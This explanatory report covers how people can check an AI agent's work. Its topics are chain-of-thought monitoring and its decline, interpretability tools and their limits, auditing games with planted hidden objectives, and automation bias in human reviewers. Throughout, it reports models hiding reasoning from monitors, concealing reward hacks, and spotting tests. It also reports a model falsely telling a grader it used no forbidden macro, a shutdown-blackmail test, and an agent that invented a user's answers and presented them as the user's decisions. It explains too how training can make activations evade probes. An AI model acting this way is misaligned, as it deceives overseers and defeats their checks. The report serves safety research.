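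AISI published its own measurements in December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, recent models evaded monitoring more often than earlier ones.

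The hospital's analysis would take a statistician days, so an agent would probably still have to write down much of its reasoning. But many of the decisions that could ruin the analysis, such as which patients to leave out, take a person much less than 40 minutes. Results on mathematics problems, though only a rough guide to such decisions, suggest that an agent can increasingly make them without writing anything down.

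Models also notice when they are being tested. In one set of pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A monitor's test score may therefore not predict how well it works in ordinary use. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

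### Training models to write more informative text

Developers may be able to push the other way. Anwar and colleagues reward a model for reasoning that makes its own output predictable, without telling it what a monitor looks for. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for a pair consisting of reasoning *z* and output *o* is

(1/length of *o*) × [log *p*(*o* | *z*) − log(average of *p*(*o* | *z*′) over all the chains of thought *z*′)]

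Suppose the model writes four chains of thought, and one of them leads to the output "no effect". That output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the part in square brackets is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning were so vague that "no effect" was equally likely after all four, the part in brackets would be log 1, which is 0.

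A model could cheat by inventing a private code, for example by starting with "Well" whenever it was about to report no effect. To discourage this, the method penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. It also concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, because the average informativeness could rise without the worst cases improving.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding it from a monitor. Before the new training, the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other attempts. Afterwards it caught 37.4% and wrongly flagged 3.9%. Without the penalty, it caught 54.5% but wrongly flagged 20.1%. When a model was rewarded only for writing more, the monitor caught just 3.9% of the hacks, so longer text wasn't the reason for the improvement.

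They also used the method on a model that had been trained to write shorter reasoning. On one set of science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

In the cheating experiment, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to look monitorable while remaining able to conceal things. Their method lowers that risk by giving the model no particular monitor to beat.

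Yan and Hewitt's remedy applies when the reward is flawed. They show another model a range of attempts with their scores and ask it to guess what the reward favours. They then put the best guess into the prompt during training, so that the model being trained reasons about the reward openly. One model wrote that it needed to produce a buggy solution. The method raised the two monitorability scores by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points, and nobody had to know in advance what was wrong with the reward.

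### What developers could disclose

A hospital can't run any of this training, and the developer may hide the agent's raw reasoning for fear that competitors would train models on it. The hospital therefore has to rely on what the developer publishes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes one disclosure for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on.

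| Condition | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning down, and needs to for hard tasks | Access to the raw text for qualified outsiders, with relevant details of the network's design |
| People can read the text | A score for how easily a person can follow it |
| The text matches the computation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
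| The text adds something to a record of actions | How much better a monitor does with the text than without it |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have together published all five items, but each has published only some of them. Davies and Bearman let developers choose their own tests, partly to make the measures harder to game. That seems a mistake for anyone who wants to compare companies, because comparing scores from different private tests reveals very little.

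Disclosure doesn't stop monitorability from falling. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway in September. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) calls for every leading company to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning improves with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then estimate how much longer monitoring is likely to be useful.

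### How much a clean trace is worth

Incriminating text in a model's reasoning is strong evidence because someone can usually confirm it. If the reasoning mentions forty groupings, someone can check the agent's log to see whether it ran them. OpenAI has said that its monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July if the monitor had been running.

The value of a clean trace depends on how often the monitor catches problems. Suppose that one in ten of an agent's reports involves cheating, and that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If it catches 90% of the cheating, a clean result lowers the chance of cheating from 10% to about 1%. If it catches 18%, as in Yan and Hewitt's experiment, the chance only falls to about 9%.

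If a good monitor finds nothing suspicious in the trace, the agent probably didn't write out a long plan to mislead the hospital. The stated reasons may still not be the real ones, and the 12% may still be wrong, since an honest agent can use a bad method. Before relying on the trace, the hospital should count the analyses in the agent's log and check that the reasoning accounts for each one.

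## Examining what happens inside the model

A log records what the hospital's agent ran, and the agent's written reasoning may explain why. But neither may help if the agent decided in a single pass to leave out patients over 80. The model still computed that decision through its activations, the numbers it produces as it processes each fragment of text. Anyone with the weights can record these numbers exactly, but working out what they represent is hard, and is the aim of a field called interpretability. The hospital doesn't have the weights of a commercial model, so it would need the developer or an outside auditor to examine the activations.

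### Reading a known property with a probe

A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates from an activation whether a particular property is present, such as whether an agent is inventing the figures it writes. Researchers record activations from cases where they know the answer, and fit one weight to each number in the activation. If *h* is the activation, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the estimated probability is

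*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *w* · *h* means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only three, with *w* = (2, −1, 0.5) and *b* = −1.

| Case | Activation | *w* · *h* + *b* | Estimated probability of invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a figure | (1.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 2.0 | 88% |
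| The agent copies a figure from a file | (0.3, 0.9, 0.2) | −1.2 | 23% |

Probes take so little compute that they can be run on everything a model writes. However, they detect only properties that somebody thought to look for, and they can learn shortcuts. If all the invented figures in the training cases were sums of money, the probe might just detect money. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the property. A network's activations could reveal which hospital a scan came from even if its diagnosis doesn't depend on the hospital.

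### Finding the active features

Researchers who don't know what to look for can use a *sparse autoencoder*. It learns a large dictionary of *features*, which are patterns in the activations that often correspond to a recognisable idea. It then approximates each activation as a sum of a few features:

*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a feature's fixed pattern, scaled to length 1. Each *f* is the feature's strength in this activation, which is never negative and usually zero. Training looks for patterns and strengths that minimise the average of

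‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features used, weighted by λ. With λ = 0.1, a description that uses two features with strengths 3 and 1 and leaves a squared distance of 0.2 has a loss of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. A perfect description that uses twenty features with a total strength of 9 has a loss of 0.9, so training favors the shorter description.

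A person or another model has to name each of the autoencoder's features by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common.

### Tracing causes and testing them

An *attribution graph* shows which features led to a particular output. A simple way to estimate a feature's contribution is to multiply its strength by how quickly the output's score changes as that strength changes.

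*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the attribution graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. This feature outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result, so the answer Claude reported hadn't come from the tool.

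In 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that reading these graphs takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The hospital agent's reasoning could be thousands of words long.

The links in a graph are also only estimates. To test whether a feature matters, researchers can change its activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes as predicted. In *steering*, they add a multiple of some pattern *v* to the model's activations *h*, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. They should also try random patterns of the same size, because any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes. Simple steering was more effective than complex methods in Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognised tests, according to Nanda (2025) in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

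### Turning activations into sentences

Somebody has to label a sparse autoencoder's features, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that works well can fail when the data change. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English instead. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two models, both adapted from copies of the model under study:

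1. The original model processes some text, and researchers record one activation, *h*, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
2. The first model, the verbaliser, receives *h* and writes a description, *z*, of up to about 500 word fragments.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser's most useful descriptions more likely.

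Both models train to reduce the same error, the average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², where AR(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this with the error from always guessing the average activation. If that guess had an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor an error of 0.15, the NLA would explain 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance. Anthropic's NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

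This error can be low even when the description is unreadable or false. In some early experiments, the verbaliser's text became garbled even as the rebuilding improved. Anthropic therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. Claude was told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Later training also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from this style. This kept the descriptions readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduced unknown biases. Some of what a description attributes to a model may be Claude's idea of what a model would be thinking.

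An intervention can show whether a description captures something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". However, the steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd.

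### Signs that a model recognised a test

Anthropic has used NLAs to audit models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if it had concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a shortcut in code) that its instructions forbade, and added a line to the program claiming that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

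The audits also looked for signs that a model recognised a test without saying so. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in real use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

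To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each response and had another model read the NLA's description of each one. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of tests. On 7 of those 10 sets, it never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

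A response counts as aware if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, which makes false alarms more likely. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning one, about 5% of responses would count as aware by mistake. The low rate in ordinary use suggests that there were few false alarms. Chance errors also would not easily explain the results of two further experiments. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the measured rate on all six sets of tests tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting test questions to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven sets tried.

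The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, perhaps because it samples only 50 positions in a long response. It is therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model knows it is being tested. Recognising a public set of programming problems is not a sign of bad intentions.

### Planting a flaw and looking for it

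In an *auditing game*, researchers train a hidden flaw into a model and ask other people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with a model that secretly aimed for high scores from the *reward model*, the system that scores answers during training. They gave it invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Jermyn, who worked on the project, said the aim was to find out whether such audits are feasible. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team failed to find it, and could query the model but had neither its weights nor its training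 data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with a similar model and an AI agent as the auditor. The agent won if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA's output sometimes named the fictional Oxford study, although the NLA's own training text didn't include those documents.

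Even with the NLA, which was a clear improvement, the agent failed in about six of every seven audits. Twenty audits would have a 94% chance of at least one success if each had an independent 13% chance, but in practice they would miss many of the same things, and somebody would have to recognise the one correct report. The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer included descriptions of some of the habits but no mention of reward models. When the auditor could search just the early training text, which contained the fictional study, the search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

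NLAs can also work on customised models, which matters because many companies adapt a general model for their own use. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused NLAs on lightly retrained models, and the rebuilding got noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models they studied. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbaliser couldn't have copied the word from the text, but the hints may have helped it guess.

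### Good rebuilding, false sentences

A description can be mostly wrong even when it can be used to reconstruct an activation accurately. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. The original text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the subject was somebody's real name, but gave three invented names instead of the real one.

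The descriptions were still informative. A model that saw only the descriptions could answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. The figures for unsupported claims also overstate the problem somewhat, because they include anything that isn't in the text. For example, a correct statement that the model being studied planned to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported, although this doesn't explain the invented names.

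Researchers disagree about whether more training reduces false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained three new NLAs on open models, unsupported claims became more common as the NLAs got better at rebuilding activations. Lek's team reduced this increase by scoring descriptions on how well they predict a range of possible activations instead of a single one.

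*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows why the training lets false claims through. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in an NLA's descriptions and measured whether the rebuilt activation got worse. It got clearly worse for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter. But the result suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the general subject, so training barely penalises the verbaliser for getting a name or number wrong.

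Dingeto also trained small NLAs on invented stories in which he knew every fact. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code. For example, a verbaliser might falsely write that a character was a baker whenever the story took place at night, and the reconstructor would have learned that "baker" meant night. Replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately exposed these codes, because the false wording no longer helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of such codes in their much larger NLAs, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the rebuilding only slightly worse.

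Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. Bazzani and Mossing also found that long training improved some abilities useful in audits and harmed others, even while the rebuilding kept improving.

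Readers of these descriptions should rely mainly on themes that recur at several positions, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes and repeated claims were each more often true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

### Explaining ordinary behaviour

Auditing games may make these tools look better than they are, because a planted flaw tends to leave something strange in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. But ordinary behaviour usually has its cause in the conversation itself.

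In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, they asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a piece of code that chose a random number using two values named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the values "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

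Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such experiments. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would greatly affect the behaviour. Opus could also consult an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations, but none of these improved its predictions. Three of the researchers had helped create NLAs, which makes the negative result more convincing.

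The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for changes that did affect behaviour, the NLA's outputs included a causal link only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also examined four of Anthropic's published successes with NLAs, including the Russian answers. Older Claude models, given only a description of the behaviour, named the cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

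Opus was not allowed to change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The tools might also be more useful for questions that no change to the prompt can answer, but it is hardest to tell whether a tool is right on those questions. When a prompt change can answer the question, it is the better method, and it doesn't require the weights. A full investigation of one behaviour, with around ten such changes, cost Karvonen and colleagues one or two dollars.

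### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even with a perfect tool for reading activations, people would still need a way to get a model to reveal what it knows when they can't check the answer. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People would see nothing wrong, even though the system's activations might represent the theft.

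Suppose researchers train a probe on these activations to predict whether the diamond is still there, using the viewers' judgements as labels. The probe could learn to detect whether the diamond is there, or whether a person watching would believe it is. These answers differ only when the camera footage misleads the viewers.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose doctors label 1,000 medical claims as true or false and get 50 wrong. A probe that reads the truth matches 950 of the labels, while one that reads what doctors believe matches all 1,000, so training favours the second probe. If the 50 mistakes were removed, both probes would match every remaining label. Researchers can try to tell them apart using claims that doctors usually get wrong but that later trials have settled. A probe that does well on these is more likely to read the truth, though it may still fail on mistakes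 that nobody has discovered.

Models sometimes represent things they can't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the native language of an essay's author, the period of a book, and the age group of a blogger. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But the researchers knew the right answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the result doesn't show that an NLA could reveal a fact that nobody knows. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the problems that are hard to supervise.

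### Why training against a probe spoils it

Even with a good probe for invented figures, penalising the model whenever the probe detects one has the same problem as penalising suspicious written reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer inventing figures or by inventing them with activations that the probe doesn't detect.

The second option can be very easy. In the earlier example, the activation for an invented figure was (1.5, 0.2, 0.4), and the probe gave it 88%. Changing the activation to about (−0.02, 0.96, 0.02) lowers the estimate to 12%. Suppose a later layer of the network uses the first number plus twice the second. That sum is 1.9 both before and after the change, so the layer receives the same signal and the model can go on inventing figures. With thousands of numbers instead of three, there are far more ways to do this. Developers can cause the same problem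 more slowly if they keep adjusting a model until the probe finds nothing.

Dingeto's experiments show how training can damage these tools. He trained small models to produce activations that were easier to rebuild from descriptions. The models predicted text as well as before, but facts that had been readable in their activations disappeared, and even newly fitted probes couldn't recover them. In other runs, ordinary further training made existing probes almost useless within 1,500 steps, but the facts were still there, and recalibrating the probes restored their accuracy. Developers should therefore retest their probes after every update. Dingeto didn't train a model to escape a detector of bad behaviour in either experiment, so the results don't show how quickly that would happen in a commercial model.

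Training can also make activations easier to read. Dingeto trained models to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple formula could extract, then tested the models with probes not used in training. On a small language model, this raised the chance that a probe would rank a true claim above a false one from 82% to 96%. But the method works only for facts that someone chose in advance and could label correctly.

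### What this adds to a decision about one output

Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts. In December 2026, it said it now concentrates on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, which makes monitoring activations more urgent. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from full understanding a year earlier.

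Most of this work concerns whole models, and an unreliable tool can still be useful for studying them. Suppose an agent invents figures in one report in 1,000, and a probe catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of honest reports. Out of 100,000 reports, it would flag 80 of the 100 bad ones and 999 honest ones. If it flagged 3,000 out of 100,000 reports from the agent's next version, instead of about 1,080, the developer would have good reason to investigate, even without knowing which flags were right.

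If a hospital had one flagged report, the chance that the agent invented a figure in it would be 80 in 1,079, or about 7%. That is far higher than the original 0.1%, and enough to justify checking the figures against the records, but not to reject the report. A report without a flag would have about a 0.02% chance of containing an invented figure. The missing flag adds little reassurance, because the chance was already very low and the probe does not check for other kinds of mistake.

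An internal examination is most useful when it suggests something specific to check. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and the model invented a result without disclosing it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records", which could prompt a reviewer to ask for the original record. An examination might also suggest that the hospital agent's 12% came from a published trial the model had memorized, much as Claude's 491 came from its own calculation instead of the tool. The hospital could test this without access to the model's weights by altering a copy of its records to show a 5% reduction and running the agent again. If the report still gives 12%, the figure didn't come from the records.

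## What human reviewers miss

Someone at the hospital still has to open the agent's second report and notice that it gives 12% instead of 5%. Nearly every check ends with a person who reads something and makes a decision. That person has an error rate, which the hospital can measure.

### The jobs that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined what happens to the operators of an industrial plant after engineers automate it. The engineers may see the operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operators keep the rest, including taking over when the automatic system fails.

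Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with very few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and an emergency takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants relied on skills their staff had learned by running plants by hand, and that later operators would never learn those skills.

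Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, which makes it hard to monitor for faults. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also describes checking a computer's decisions as "an impossible task" for the operator if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator does.

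The same could happen to a statistician who reviews agents' analyses but no longer does any. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift. She added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice. The hospital could have its statistician answer one question in ten from scratch, which would also provide an independent result to compare with the agent's.

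### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

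| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, probably more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. But *Black Box Warning* cites a study of a real product in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

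Warnings and training may not stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that compared physicians given flawed advice with others given error-free advice. According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to spot its errors, and they still tended to follow confident recommendations. Because all of them had the training, the trial can't show whether training reduced the problem.

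### Separating reliance from accuracy

Following a machine's advice is often right. To find out when it does harm, researchers need to compare people's judgements of the same cases with and without the advice.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI system's findings and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and was 19 both times for very experienced readers. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, especially since the experts in the mammogram experiment were not.

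*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* asked people to interpret X-rays, then let them revise their answers after seeing an AI system's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the feedback raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time (0.26 × 13.4 is roughly 0.74 × 4.8). Students gained 13.0 points when the AI was right but lost 9.6 when it was wrong, which puts their threshold at about 42%. Almost any usable system would pass both thresholds, but higher average accuracy is of little use to a hospital if the remaining errors are the most serious ones.

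The loss of 4.8 points is far smaller than the losses in the mammogram experiment. This may be because people had to make their own judgement first, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. There is better evidence from research on *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's answer, for example by committing to their own answer first. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a hospital may have to require them.

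The hospital can use this method when its doctor checks 300 of the agent's discharge notes. The doctor should first decide whether each readmission was planned, and only then look at what the agent decided.

### Why explanations persuade people of wrong answers

A language model can argue fluently for a right or a wrong answer, so fluency is weak evidence that the answer is right. Reviewers who rely on it will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

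Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 85% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The reviewer's correct decisions rise from 68 to 74, because most of the answers are right and the reviewer now accepts more of them. Researchers who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped, even though the number of wrong answers accepted rose from 8 to 14.

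Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which explanations by language models made people more efficient at checking facts but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Advice can also make people more confident without giving them a good reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists kept their rating of a mammogram after seeing an AI system's output but changed how confident they were. They said this was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

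Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that AI assistance improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. A clerk can verify the 12% by counting the patients on a list of those readmitted, but not by reading a paragraph about how the new drug works.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train models to maximize a score that predicts people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot.

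Human evaluators checked model outputs in two tasks. In the first, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

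For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards. One imitated the general preferences of chatbot users, and the other imitated people's ratings of arguments about such passages. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
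|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the answers barely became more correct. The evaluators didn't put in less effort, and students checking the trained model's programs spent slightly longer on them. The invented evidence in the trained model's arguments was more convincing, and its wrong programs were harder to read. Some of those programs passed every test the students wrote.

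This result is now doubtful evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, although people have often cited it as such. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious flaws. In the reading task, the training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that calculated the reward was never given the passage. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model, and gave the full passages to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that the model was gaming the reward. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or the programming experiment. The training program had also cut short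 about 30% of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment.

Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion, replying that many companies have to shorten their training texts and that people in a hurry can't check a long article either. Chandna and colleagues make the better case about ordinary training, since a competent developer would try to give the model enough information to answer. But the flawed experiment resembles a review in which the reviewer can't follow the system's work. If whoever scores the answers can't tell which are right, training can only reward answers that look right. The flaws also don't change the finding that evaluators with three minutes per answer accepted up to 70% of the wrong ones.

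### What agents report about their own work

Reviewers with little time usually read the agent's summary. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce (2026) examined how often such summaries mislead people in 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. It defined *overselling* as giving a reasonable user the impression that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the agent's own records show. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions. At that rate, someone who ran 50 independent sessions would have about a 60% chance of encountering it at least once.

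In one session, an agent had to interview a user and record the user's decisions in a file. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user asked where the answers had come from.

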